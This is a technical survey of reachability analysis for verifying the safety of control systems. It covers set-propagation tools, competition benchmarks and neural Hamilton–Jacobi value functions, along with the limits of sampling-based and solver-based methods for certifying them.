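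A better shape, such as a zonotope, also helps. A square is a zonotope with two generators, and it remains one when rotated, so it can be represented exactly without an enclosure. With inputs, though, the list of generators grows, and each time a tool shortens the list, it adds corners to the set that carry into later steps. Tools can allow longer lists, but these require more computation. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes the linear-systems results of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between verification tools. The tool CORA used up to 400 generators per dimension to prove a bound on the spacing of three vehicles that can lose radio contact, and up to 800 for a tighter bound.

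### Small sets with large matrices

Bogomolov and colleagues split the sets into small pieces but leave the matrix whole. They group the state variables into pairs and compute a two-dimensional set for each pair:

Xi(k) = Φi1^k X1(0) ⊕ Φi2^k X2(0) ⊕ … ⊕ Wi(k).

Here Φij^k is the 2-by-2 block of the matrix power Φ^k that describes how the starting values of pair j affect pair i after k steps. Because the tool calculates the power from the full matrix, the block includes every indirect influence through other variables, and the analysis doesn't have to replace any coupling with a disturbance.

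They chose pairs because a polygon can approximate a two-dimensional set to within an error ε using on the order of 1/√ε edges, whereas the number of faces needed in higher dimensions grows exponentially with the dimension.

The method introduces error in two places. First, the tool must enclose the initial set in a product of two-dimensional sets. This is exact for a box, but usually not for the enlarged initial set that covers the time between steps. Second, the result is also a product, so it loses any relationship between variables in different pairs. Apart from these errors, each pair's set is an exact projection if V is constant, up to the accuracy of the polygons. Bounds on single variables can therefore be tight even when bounds on combinations of variables are loose. For a square rotated by 45 degrees, with each variable in its own group, the method gives the exact ranges of x1 and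 x2 but doubles the range of x1 + x2.

In discrete time, the method verified seven of nine engineering benchmarks using the same time step as an earlier tool, Hylaa. The properties in the other two combined at least half of the variables. With a larger time step, the method verified both in discrete time, but not in continuous time.

For a 270-variable model, the method computed bounds on every variable in 160 seconds, compared with 8,120 seconds for the established tool SpaceEx. The one bound compared was 14.5% wider than SpaceEx's. Across the six models that both tools could analyse, the method's bounds were less than 22% wider in all but one case, where the difference was 82%. The continuous-time analysis of the largest model, a circuit with 10,913 variables, took 392 seconds on a laptop. The property being checked involved only two variables, so the analysis did not need the sets for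 all the other pairs.

### A billion variables

Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, went much further by using additional structure. In a linear system without inputs, the state at time t is e^(At) times the initial state. For a million variables this matrix would fill 8 terabytes, but most questions need only a small part of it. If the initial states vary in i independent ways and failure depends on o combinations of variables, the analysis needs only the o-by-i matrix

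C e^(At) E.

The matrix E turns the i uncertain quantities into a full initial state, and C extracts the o combinations. One simulation of the full system gives a column of the product, and one simulation of the transposed system gives a row, so the number of simulations needed is the smaller of i and o. A linear program then checks at each time step whether any permitted initial state leads to failure.

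Their small example is a point that follows dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x. It starts at x = −5 with y between 0 and 1, and failure means x = 4. If y0 is the starting value of y, then

x(t) = −5 cos t + y0 sin t.

The method checks every π/4 time units up to π, and at time 3π/4 it finds that the start y0 = 0.66 leads to failure. Checking only at discrete times can miss failures, however. If y0 had been limited to values between 0 and 0.5, none of the checks would have found a failure, even though x moves from −5 to 5 and every trajectory therefore passes through 4.

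The billion-variable model describes heat spreading through a block on a mesh of 1,000 points per side. One region starts at an unknown temperature between 0.9 and 1.1, the rest starts at 0, and the question is how hot the centre becomes. With one unknown starting temperature and one temperature to track, i and o both equal 1. Since the model is linear, the temperature at the centre is the unknown starting temperature multiplied by a fixed function of time. A single simulation computes that function. The reachable set at any moment is a line segment in a billion-dimensional space.

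The simulation is feasible because each row of A has only about seven non-zero entries. The algorithm approximates e^(At)v, where v is the starting vector, by a combination of v, Av, A²v and so on. Because A is symmetric, the algorithm can discard old vectors instead of storing 46 terabytes of them. Bak and colleagues report a run time of about 30 hours in the text but 13 hours 26 minutes in the results table.

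The fine mesh makes the model more accurate. The predicted peak temperature is 0.0297 with 10 points per side, 0.0101 with 100 and 0.0088 with 1,000. The proof covers only the chosen time steps, and the software uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic without tracking rounding errors.

In a second test with many more uncertain quantities, Bak and colleagues copied a 28-variable helicopter model 2.7 million times, which gave 76 million variables, 22 million of them with uncertain initial values. The analysis took 79 minutes. It was feasible because failure depended on a single number, the average of one variable over all the copies.

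### What current tools can handle

The 2026 competition used the same heat problem with smaller meshes and a longer horizon. Althoff and colleagues report these times in seconds for CORA and JuliaReach, the two tools that took part. A dash means the tool produced no result.

| State variables | CORA, continuous time | JuliaReach, continuous time | JuliaReach, discrete time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
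| 1,000 | 3.04 | 2.60 | 0.66 |
| 8,000 | 21.8 | – | 95.6 |
| 125,000 | 1,193 | – | 3,180 |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | – |

In 2018, Bak and colleagues solved a million-variable version in 7.4 seconds with a method that took full advantage of the problem's symmetry. They worked in discrete time and over half the horizon. The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless the analyst also states the problem's structure.

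Randomly generated problems give a better idea of what a user can expect, because developers cannot tune their tools for them in advance. The organisers place the unsafe sets close to the reachable set, so loose enclosures fail. CORA solved a problem with 5,000 state variables and five inputs in 26.7 seconds. JuliaReach solved problems with up to 100 variables.

Inputs that vary over time can make the analysis much slower. In a 2,000-variable model of a beam under an uncertain load, JuliaReach took 3.74 seconds when the load was constant and 869 seconds when it could change at any moment, which required a time step 900 times smaller. CORA's time rose only from 37 to 68 seconds.

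The dimensions are much lower for nonlinear systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026), the companion report on nonlinear systems, describes seven benchmarks, six of which have between two and ten variables. The seventh is a power grid with 15 variables governed by differential equations and 27 determined by algebraic equations. Only CORA solved this benchmark, in 299 seconds.

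### Why nonlinear models are harder

A linear system moves every state with the same matrix, but for a nonlinear system, tools must approximate the motion separately around each region, and the error grows with the size of the set. CORA often uses a linear model and treats its error as an added input. JuliaReach uses Taylor models. It computes a polynomial, proposes an interval for the error, and checks that integrating the equation once more maps that interval into itself. If the check fails, it enlarges the interval or shortens the time step.

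A seven-variable model of enzyme activity shows how much the size of the initial set matters. When the organisers made the initial ranges ten times as wide, the tool DynIbex took 1,820 seconds instead of 12 and had to split the initial set into 64 pieces. Its final range for one variable widened from 0.01 to 2.07. JuliaReach took about a second in both cases, and its final range widened from 0.003 to 0.031. Splitting brings back the curse of dimensionality, because halving the range of each of n variables produces 2^n pieces.

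Decomposition can help here too. In 2016, Xin Chen and Sriram Sankaranarayanan published a method for nonlinear systems. According to Bogomolov and colleagues, it analyses each subsystem over time and passes the results to the other subsystems as time-varying intervals. Each subsystem then has few variables, but the intervals do not record how the variables change together.

For the rotating point, suppose x and y form separate subsystems, and each treats the other as an arbitrary signal within its current interval. If both intervals have half-width w, each half-width grows at rate w. After one full turn, the intervals are e^(2π), or about 535, times as wide. Wrapping a square in infinitely small steps gives the same growth. For the power grid, Geretti and colleagues explain that analysing two subsystems separately would have caused a large error, so CORA propagated the full state and used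 the subsystems only to bound the linearisation error.

Random sampling does not avoid the problem either. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that the number of independent random trajectories needed to recover a reachable set to within a distance r can grow as (e^(LT)/r)^n, where L limits how fast the motion can vary between states and T is the horizon.

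### Why an opposing player changes the problem

Set propagation certifies a system only if every possible input keeps it safe. In the two-account example, if the balances start at (1.5, 0.7) and the transfers are arbitrary, the forward set after one time unit is a line segment from (−0.5, 0.7) to (1.5, −1.3). This segment contains failures, even though a steady rate of −0.4 would keep both accounts positive. If the analyst fixes that rate in advance, set propagation proves that the starting state is safe. The method can therefore check a given controller, but it does not find all the states that some controller could keep safe.

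The competition's traffic benchmark uses this approach. A car follows a planned path under a fixed feedback controller, while measurement errors and disturbances vary within known limits. CORA verified it in 152 seconds. JuliaReach took 32 seconds on an easier version in which the disturbances stay constant.

If the controller can still choose its input, the best choice depends on the state. In the two-account example, a manager protecting the smaller balance would send money to whichever account has less. The original model is linear, but the motion under this policy is not, so a few simulations cannot determine how every other state moves.

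A tool can also work backward through the game. For a linear model, each step first enlarges the current unsafe set by the possible disturbances, then trims it to the states that no control can move out of the enlarged set. Zonotopes can represent the enlarged set exactly, but in three or more dimensions the trimmed set is generally not a zonotope, so the tool has to approximate it.

The unsafe set may not be convex, either. In the two-account example, it consists of the states where x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 or x1 + x2 ≤ 2, and the smallest convex set that contains them is the entire plane. A single zonotope, ellipsoid or support function would therefore classify every state as unsafe. Bansal and colleagues point to scalable backward methods that use polytopes or ellipsoids for linear models, but those methods also restrict the shape of the set. Hamilton–Jacobi methods don't, but they are subject to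 the curse of dimensionality.

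## Replacing the grid with a neural network

An analyst can represent the value function with a neural network instead of a grid. The network, a formula with adjustable numbers called weights, takes the state x and the time t and returns an estimate W of V(x, t). Training still uses the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, so the method remains as general as a grid solver, but it leaves an error of unknown size and sign at every state.

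### Training on the equation

*DeepReach* (2020) introduced the standard version. Bansal and Tomlin train the network without knowing the true V except at the final time, where it equals the failure margin l(x). At each training step, they draw 65,000 random states, compute W and its derivatives there, and insert them into the variational inequality. The residual is the amount by which the result differs from zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss that combines the average residual with the average error at the final time.

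Training begins at the final time and gradually extends to earlier times, because V at one moment depends on V just afterwards. The network uses sine functions between its layers because the residual depends on derivatives, which more common functions represent poorly. In the two-aircraft game, those more common functions gave mean squared errors about ten times as large.

The network's size and training time grow slowly with dimension. Each extra state variable adds 512 weights. Training took 16 hours for the two-aircraft game in three relative coordinates and 17 hours for the same game in six absolute coordinates, with almost the same accuracy. A nine-dimensional game with two evaders and one pursuer took 20 hours. Its solution includes states from which the pursuer can force the evaders to collide with each other. Solving the game pair by pair misses these states, which are leaking corners.

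In nine dimensions, the main training phase evaluates about 6.5 billion points. A regular grid with that many points over the nine state variables and time would have fewer than 10 per axis, so the network has to interpolate across large gaps. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect to escape the curse of dimensionality in general, but they suggest that many robotic systems have value functions with a simple underlying structure. They also acknowledge that prediction errors make safety guarantees difficult.

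### Exact boundary conditions and simulated runs

Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, build the final condition into the formula:

W(x, t) = l(x) + (T − t) · N(x, t),

where N is the network's output. At t = T the second term vanishes, so W equals l whatever the weights are. In a six-dimensional rocket-landing problem, this version certified 33.4% of the state space after a statistical correction for learning errors, compared with 0.4% for DeepReach.

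*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) adds simulated runs as training examples. From a random state and time, it tries 100 control sequences, keeps the best, and searches around it again, for ten rounds in total. The disturbance follows the worst direction according to the current network. The smallest margin along the best run becomes a label for the starting state. A second set of labels comes from runs with the roles of control and disturbance swapped.

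Without a disturbance, such a label would be a lower bound on V, apart from time-step errors, because some control achieved it. But the label can be too high when the disturbance comes from an imperfect network. If a run stops early, the label also depends on the network's estimate for the rest of the horizon.

In a six-dimensional pursuit game, the true unsafe set filled 7.51% of the test region. MADR's set filled 7.82% and DeepReach's filled 4.60%, so DeepReach missed at least 39% of the unsafe set. The published overlap scores, 0.997 for MADR and 0.969 for DeepReach, hide this difference because they match the overlap of the safe sets, which fill most of the region. For the unsafe sets, DeepReach's score could not exceed 0.61. Teoh and colleagues also trained networks for a 13-dimensional quadrotor in wind and a 20-dimensional game between two drones, but they leave error bounds and formal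 guarantees to future work.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Park and Tu (2026) place the training points along simulated trajectories. On a 40-dimensional benchmark, this reduced the relative error from 1.77 to 0.10; a relative error above 1 means the errors are larger than the values themselves. The states their network classified as safe overlapped almost perfectly with those its controller kept safe, with a score of 0.99. The score was lower, at 0.74, for a racing car with only seven variables.

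### Small residuals and wrong answers

In the two-account example, a badly wrong function can have a residual of zero at practically every sampled point. Take W = min{x1, x2}, the margin rebuilt from separate analyses of the two accounts. Where x1 is smaller, W does not change with time and the manager can hold the first account steady, so H = 0 and the residual is zero. The same is true where x2 is smaller. W also has the correct values at the final time. It fails to satisfy the equation only on the line x1 = x2, where it has a fold and therefore no gradient, and random points almost never land on that line. Yet at (0.8, 0.8), with one time unit left, W is too high by 1. A network that outputs zero everywhere produces exactly this W in the formula of Singh and colleagues.

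Suppose the network rounds off the fold wherever the balances differ by less than 0.005. In the middle of this strip, the gradient is (½, ½), which gives a residual of size 1. If both balances range from 0 to 2, the average residual is only about 0.0025, but W is still too high by about 1 at (0.8, 0.8). Narrowing the strip brings the average arbitrarily close to zero, while the largest residual stays at 1. A small average residual therefore does not bound the error in W.

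Neural networks can learn functions with small residuals but wrong values. In *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026) trained 120 networks on a pursuit game with a known solution, in one, two and four dimensions. One standard design reached small residuals but wrong values in all 30 of its runs. Another, which received the distance between the players as an input, found the right solution in all 30 of its runs.

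In *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?* (2022), Wang, Li and colleagues prove that the usual mean squared residual is unsuitable for a wide class of control problems, and they recommend training on the largest residual instead. *Solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations by residual minimization of monotone finite-difference discretizations* (2026) replaces exact derivatives with differences between neighbouring points, which can detect a fold because the points can lie on either side of it.

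*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) proves that if the largest residual and the largest error at the final time both go to zero over a sequence of networks, then W converges uniformly to V, meaning its largest error also goes to zero. The rounded fold does not contradict this result, because its largest residual never shrinks.

The theorem assumes bounded inputs and speeds, trajectories that stay in a bounded region, and a value function with a smoothly varying gradient. Hofgard considers the last assumption unproblematic for the two-aircraft game, but Bansal and Tomlin note that the surface of its tube is not differentiable everywhere. The failure margin of that game also has a kink at the centre of the collision disc. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not bound the error of any particular network. The program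 can also only estimate the largest residual from samples. Even so, five minutes of training on that estimate visibly improved a DeepReach network that had already trained for 16 hours.

### From the residual to a bound on the value

Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, prove a bound that does apply to a single network. Let τ = T − t be the time left, and let

r = ∂W/∂τ − H

be the signed residual, with H computed from the gradient of W. Suppose that W is differentiable, that W ≤ l everywhere, and that r ≤ δ everywhere for some δ ≥ 0. Then every truly unsafe state satisfies W ≤ δT. The argument follows a trajectory from a state x with time τ left:

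1. The controller always applies the control that attains the maximum in H.
2. Whatever the disturbance does, the motion of the state changes W at a rate of at least H, and the passing of time changes it at the rate −∂W/∂τ. In total, W changes at a rate of at least −r, which is at least −δ.
3. Over the remaining time, W therefore falls by at most δτ.
4. The margin l is never below W, so the smallest margin along the trajectory is at least W(x, τ) − δτ. The best control does at least as well, so V ≥ W − δτ.
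5. If x is unsafe, V ≤ 0, and therefore W ≤ δτ ≤ δT.

Givens and colleagues reach the same result by subtracting δτ from W, which makes the signed residual zero or negative. They then apply the comparison principle, a theorem that a subsolution never exceeds the true solution. This way, they don't have to show that a trajectory exists when the control jumps.

If δ = 0, W is a subsolution and its unsafe set needs no correction. For the rounded fold, δ = 1. With a horizon of 1, the bound then certifies only states where both balances exceed about 1, which are roughly the states the manager could certify without any transfers.

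Only a positive r can make the result unsound, while a negative r adds false alarms, but DeepReach's loss penalises both equally. In tests by Givens and colleagues, DeepReach's W was above the true V, which is the unsafe direction, at 34% of states in the three-dimensional aircraft game and 53% in the six-dimensional version. Better training does not necessarily remove this error. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* proves that, without a disturbance, any function that satisfies the two-sided equation at almost every point lies at or above V. The folded function is an example.

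### Training towards a subsolution

ConDR, short for Conservative DeepReach, first builds the condition W ≤ l into the formula:

W = l − τ · softplus(N), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z).

Softplus is always positive, so W equals l at the final time and lies below it at all earlier times. The loss then has three terms, with weights 1, 1.2 and 0.15:

- The average of max{0, r + ε} pushes r down to −ε or below. The safety margin ε leaves room for training errors, since r can miss its target by up to ε without becoming positive.
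- The average of min{|r + ε|, l − W} is small only if, at most points, either r is close to −ε or W is close to l. This stops W from sinking far below V.
- The average of max{0, −(r + ε)} lightly penalises values of r below −ε, which helps training.

With only the first term and ε = 0, the network classified every state as unsafe. When used as a safety filter, a program that overrides the normal controller when W ≤ 0, it led to collisions in 34.8% of runs that began in safe states, compared with 17.8% without a filter. This was presumably because its gradient no longer indicated a good escape direction.

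If training reached its target exactly, the result Vε would satisfy

V − ετ ≤ Vε ≤ V.

With ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 1, this reduces the margin by at most 0.02, compared with a collision radius of 0.25 in the aircraft games. The margin can also compensate for errors in the model. If r ≤ −ε under the modelled dynamics, and the true Hamiltonian differs from the modelled one by at most ε, W is still a subsolution for the true system. In tests with altered aircraft speeds, collision rates stayed steady until the relative change in speed was roughly ε. The same margin cannot compensate for a training error and a model error at once if each is of size ε.

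The bound requires W to be differentiable, but ConDR's formula gives W every kink in l. In the two-account example, a network with a constant output can make softplus(N) equal to ε, which gives W = min{x1, x2} − ετ. Then r = −ε everywhere off the line x1 = x2, and all three loss terms are zero at practically every sampled point. With ε = 0.02, W is 0.78 at the doomed state (0.8, 0.8). Problems with several vehicles have similar kinks, because their margin is the smallest of several distances. An analyst can replace the minimum with a smooth function that lies below it, as *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* does in a related method for changing sets of obstacles. The dangerous residual then occupies a narrow strip, which the analyst still has to check.

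### Results on four systems

Air3D and Air6D are the two-aircraft game in relative and absolute coordinates, respectively. The nine-dimensional system has three cooperating vehicles, and the 13-dimensional system is a quadrotor avoiding a cylinder. The last two systems have no disturbance and no known true solution.

| Measure | Method | Air3D | Air6D | Vehicles, 9D | Quadrotor, 13D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
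| Share of unsafe states called safe | DeepReach | 0.0022 | 0.0123 | – | – |
| | MADR | 0.0266 | 0.0196 | – | – |
| | ConDR | 0.0009 | 0.0006 | – | – |
| Sampled points that violate a subsolution condition | DeepReach | 25% | 52% | 49% | 49% |
| | MADR | 49% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| | ConDR | 1% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Runs that end in collision | No filter | 26.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| | DeepReach | 8.3% | 11.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
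| | MADR | 21.9% | 13.2% | 12.2% | 7.9% |
| | ConDR | 4.7% | 9.6% | 4.2% | 5.2% |

ConDR had the lowest rate on every measure, but it gave more false alarms. On Air6D it classified 0.65% of safe states as unsafe, compared with 0.32% for DeepReach. Results varied between training runs. On Air3D, four of the five ConDR networks missed no unsafe states in the test. The average implies that the fifth missed about 0.45%, twice DeepReach's average.

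Some of the collisions in the table may have been unavoidable, because those runs could start in doomed states. But even from starting states known to be safe, ConDR's filter allowed collisions in 7.8% of Air6D runs against a learned adversary, compared with 9.8% for DeepReach. The filter takes over only once W has fallen to zero, when the subsolution argument no longer guarantees an escape.

Part of ConDR's advantage comes from where it places the threshold. When Givens and colleagues raised each method's threshold until it missed at most 1% of the unsafe states, ConDR's unsafe set was 2% smaller than DeepReach's on Air3D but slightly larger on Air6D. But choosing that threshold requires the true solution, which is unavailable for the problems where learning is most needed. The baselines may also have been weaker than they could be, because all the networks for the aircraft games trained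 for 15,000 steps, whereas Bansal and Tomlin had used 110,000.

To estimate δ, Givens and colleagues use a sampling method from *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023). They draw 200,000 random pairs of state and time, sort the violations from smallest to largest, and take the one at rank 198,137. With 99.9% confidence, violations are no larger than this on at least 99% of the sampling distribution. The estimates for ConDR were 0.004 on Air3D, 0.033 on Air6D, 0.054 for the vehicles and 0.158 for the quadrotor. After the threshold was shifted to match, ConDR's unsafe set filled 24.7% of the vehicles' state space, compared with 37.9% for DeepReach.

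As Givens and colleagues acknowledge, this is not a formal certificate, because their theorem requires the bound to hold at every point. In the remaining 1%, r can be arbitrarily large, and a trajectory that passes through this region can lose any amount of margin. The rounded fold violates the condition on only 0.5% of the square, so this procedure would almost certainly report δ = 0 for it, even though its W is too high by about 1 at (0.8, 0.8).

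## Certifying a learned value function

Simulating the learned controller would immediately reveal the error in the rounded fold. With one time unit left, failure is unavoidable from half the states in the square, so about half the simulated runs would fail.

One way to certify a learned value function after training is to simulate many runs. This can show, with confidence 1 − β, that at most a share ε of the states in a set fail under the controller, but not which ones. The other way is to prove that W satisfies its equation, within a tolerance, at every point of a region. This shows that W is within ε of V for every state and time in that region, but so far researchers have proved it only for very small systems.

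### Counting failed runs

Lin and Bansal describe the sampling method in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. They take a candidate safe set S, which contains the states where W exceeds a chosen threshold. They draw N independent random states from S, simulate the learned controller from each, and count the number k of runs that fail. If more than a share ε of S led to failure, the probability of seeing k or fewer failures would be at most

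the sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. If this sum is at most β, the analyst can state that the failing share is at most ε, and the procedure leads to a false statement with probability at most β. This bound comes from scenario optimisation, which replaces a condition on all cases with the same condition on random samples.

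If no run fails, only the first term remains, and the requirement is (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), it is enough that

N = ln(1/β) / ε.

For ε = 0.001 and β = one in a million, N is about 13,800. Raising the confidence by squaring β to one in a trillion only doubles N, whereas dividing ε by 1,000 multiplies N by 1,000.

Conformal prediction, a general method for attaching error bounds to a model's outputs, gives the same bounds. It sorts the runs by margin. If the analyst fixes k in advance, the share of S with a margin above the (k+1)th smallest follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, however the margins are distributed. The lower tail of that distribution equals the binomial sum above. Lin and Bansal prove that the equivalence holds for split conformal prediction in general, not just for reachable tubes. With 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs, the failing share is at most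 0.021% with 90% confidence, and at most 0.027% with β = 10^(−16).

Allowing a few failures can enlarge the certified set. For three vehicles with nine state variables, a set with no observed failures filled 56% of the state space and was guaranteed to be 99.999% safe. Accepting some failures raised the volume to 81% and lowered the guarantee to 99.974%. Lin and Bansal also retrain the network on the simulated margins, giving over-cautious errors a thousandth of the weight of dangerous ones. In a rocket-landing problem with six state variables and two kinds of no-go zone, retraining increased the volume of the 99.99% safe set from zero to 19% of the state space.

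These runs include no disturbance, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Simulating a learned opponent would not cover the worst case, because a run that stays safe against one opponent may fail against a better one.

### Covering every disturbance and many candidate sets

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, do cover every allowed disturbance. Their robot has a position and a heading, and it must always be able to reach a safe region within 8 seconds. They simulate a run without disturbances and bound how far any disturbance could push the robot off course if it kept applying the same inputs. After time t, this distance is at most

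d·t + ½ · v · w · t²,

where d limits the disturbance to the robot's velocity, w limits the disturbance to its turn rate, and v is its top speed. With their numbers it grows to about 0.55 metres after 8 seconds. A run passes only if it clears every obstacle and enters the safe region with that much room to spare. The bound is pessimistic because a real controller would correct the drift.

The guarantee is still probabilistic, despite the word "certified" in the title. It holds for every disturbance, but only for most starting states.

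Their second addition corrects a common misuse of the sampling bound, which applies only to a set chosen before the test. An analyst who tries many thresholds on the same runs and reports the best one is more likely to certify a set that passed by chance. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray test 30 thresholds, each with β/30 in place of β, so that the probability of any false certificate stays below β. When β is one in a million, this raises the zero-failure sample size by only about 25%.

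With three state variables, a grid solver can check the result. The certified sets contained about 78% of the true set, and every certified state was inside it. At 128 grid points per position axis, the network and its certification took 0.86 seconds and the grid solver took 4.07. But the network learns from grid solutions, so the method only works in dimensions that a grid solver can handle.

If none of the 30 sets passes on a newly discovered obstacle map, the planner uses a smaller set that Muenprasitivej and Aksaray certified in advance. This set's failure rate, averaged over random maps, is at most 0.5%. In the tests with disturbances, the planner needed this fallback for 6 of 2,367 sets, or about 0.25%. The network performed worst in these cases, and the fallback could fail in all of them without its average failure rate exceeding 0.5%. An analyst who wants to rely on the fallback would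 have to test it separately on such maps.

### What a small share can hide

The number of samples required by the zero-failure rule does not depend on the number of state variables, but the curse of dimensionality still applies, because a cube with a fixed share of the volume spans more of each axis as the dimension grows. In ten dimensions, a cube that spans half of every axis fills 1/1,024 of the volume, or less than 0.1%. A guarantee with ε = 0.001 therefore allows every state in such a cube to be unsafe. A test with 13,800 samples would probably sample a state in a cube of that size, but it would miss a cube spanning 37% of every axis about half the time. To find a cube spanning 10% of every axis with β = one in a million, the analyst would need about 138 billion runs.

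Liu and colleagues examine when a bound on the missed share also limits how far away the missed states can be. Their results concern forward reachable sets of systems whose inputs are all fixed by a controller or absent. They make three further assumptions:

- Nearby states separate at a rate of at most L times their distance.
- The initial set has no thin spikes or inward cusps.
- The sampling density is at least a fixed fraction of the uniform density everywhere in the initial set.

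Let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. Under these assumptions, on the order of (e^(LT) · R/r)^n samples, up to a logarithm and a factor of the form 4^n, are enough to put every reachable state within a distance r of a sample. Their lower bound grows at the same exponential rate. With fewer than

(e^(LT) · R/r)^n · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2^(n+1)

independent samples, every method of estimating the set has an error above r with probability greater than δ on some problem in the class. For LT = 1, r = R/10 and δ = 5%, this is about 39,000 samples in four dimensions and 250 billion in ten.

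The lower bound does not cover methods that choose each new sample based on earlier ones, so Liu and colleagues tested one on simulated robot arms. In four dimensions, their fitted error curves imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many random samples, or 7 times as many adaptively chosen ones. In eight dimensions, the factors rise to about 65 and 23.

The share ε also depends on how the analyst drew the samples. If no set of states is more than c times as likely in operation as in the test, the probability of failure is at most cε. Suppose a ten-dimensional test draws states uniformly, but the system starts only in a cube spanning half of every axis. Then c is at least 1,024, and for ε = 0.001 the bound exceeds 1, so it provides no guarantee.

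Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) note in *From Global to Local* that their bounds apply to the sampling distributions used for verification, not to the states their racing drone visits. The same limit applies to the theorem of Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, whose robot needs a safe way out from wherever its planner has taken it. Planners look for short paths, which tend to pass close to obstacles. Every state the robot visited in their tests was inside the true safe set, which is reassuring, but their theorem does not guarantee it.

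If an opponent chooses the starting state, no value of c is large enough, because the opponent needs only one failing state and any positive ε allows one to exist. Safety then requires a guarantee that covers every state.

### From single runs to whole neighbourhoods

A simulated run can show that nearby starting states are safe too. Suppose that any run starting within a distance ρ of the simulated run's starting state, under the same inputs, stays within a distance Δ of the simulated run. If the failure margin changes by at most K per unit of distance and stays above KΔ along the simulated run, every starting state within ρ is safe. Enough of these balls of radius ρ can cover a whole region and certify every state in it, but the number needed grows exponentially with dimension.

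Smith and colleagues build on a deterministic method of this kind that Jingqi Li and colleagues published in 2025. That method computes Δ from a Lipschitz constant, a proven limit on how much one time step can stretch the distance between two states. For a drone modelled as a point with controlled acceleration and steps of 0.1 seconds, the constant is 1.051, so Δ is 4.5ρ after 30 steps, compared with an exact worst case of 3.3ρ. Δ is too large because the calculation applies the maximum stretch at every step, and the overestimate can become much larger for more complicated models over longer horizons.

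To reduce this conservatism, Smith and colleagues estimate Δ from random pairs of nearby starts and take the largest separation they observe at each step. This makes the certificate probabilistic. Their example has 12 state variables: the positions and velocities of two drones racing towards a gate. The method has four levels:

1. Once the drone is ahead of its opponent, in the target set, a planning algorithm keeps it there.
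2. If the state is in a globally certified set, based on the sampled Δ, the drone follows the learned controller.
3. Otherwise the program places a ball at the nearest point on that set's boundary and simulates runs from random states inside it. It shrinks the ball to exclude any failures and repeats the test with new samples. If a whole batch succeeds and the drone's state is in the ball, the drone follows the learned controller.
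4. If neither set contains the state, the planning algorithm steers the drone towards a certified set.

In simulations from 500 random starts, the drone won safely more often with this method than with any of the alternatives tested. However, the guarantees are much weaker than Lin and Bansal's. To keep the test fast, Smith and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, which requires 158 samples. Their global bound also measures errors as a share of all sampled pairs, including those outside the certified set, so a certified set that fills less than a tenth of the sampling region could be entirely wrong without violating the bound.

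The proof of the global bound has a further gap. It treats the separation limits for all time steps as if they held together with probability 90%, but the sampling theorem gives 90% for each step separately. Their sample-size formula for a problem with m unknowns is

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + m).

When the guarantee covers the limits at 30 steps together, m is 30 instead of 1, and the formula requires about 740 pairs. With 158 pairs, it guarantees only ε ≈ 0.47. Drawing the extra pairs would be easy, because this part of the computation takes less than a second and happens before the race.

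The number of dimensions is harder to deal with. During the race, the program evaluates the global certificate on a grid of 468 points over two of the drone's position coordinates and takes the opponent's state as given. A grid over all 12 variables with 18 points per axis would have about 10^15 points. Even with the small grid, choosing an input took 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100-millisecond control step.

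### Checking the equation on every cell

The proof route checks the equation instead of the runs, usually with a logic solver, as in CARe. The analyst writes the network and its derivatives as one explicit formula and divides the region into cells, which the solver checks separately. The solver dReal handles formulas with products, sines and exponentials. It may report a violation that is not real, because it works to a small numerical tolerance, but a report that none exists is a proof. Bound propagation can also check a cell, by passing the whole cell through the network's layers. For the rounded fold, the solver would find the bad strip, however narrow.

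Being this thorough makes the work grow exponentially with dimension again. Suppose the residual can change by up to 10 per unit of distance, and the analyst wants to bound it to within 0.05 by evaluating it at the centre of each cell. For a region 5 units wide in each dimension, this takes 500,000 cells in two dimensions and about 3 × 10^18 in six. Solvers use larger cells where the formula allows it, but published results are still limited to low dimensions.

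In 2025, Solanki and colleagues used the solver dReal in their method, CARe. If the residual is at most ε2 everywhere and the error at the final time is at most ε1, the error in W at time t is at most ε1 + ε2(T − t). They tested CARe with a 16-neuron network on a double integrator, a point whose state is its position and velocity and whose control is its acceleration. dReal proved an error bound of 0.30 in 1,367 seconds. When they tightened the bound to 0.27, it found a counterexample in 22 seconds. They trained the network near that point for three more minutes, and dReal then proved the bound in 2,735 seconds. The best bound, 0.243, took 5,537 seconds to prove. This is still a large error, because the margin function they used never falls below −0.5.

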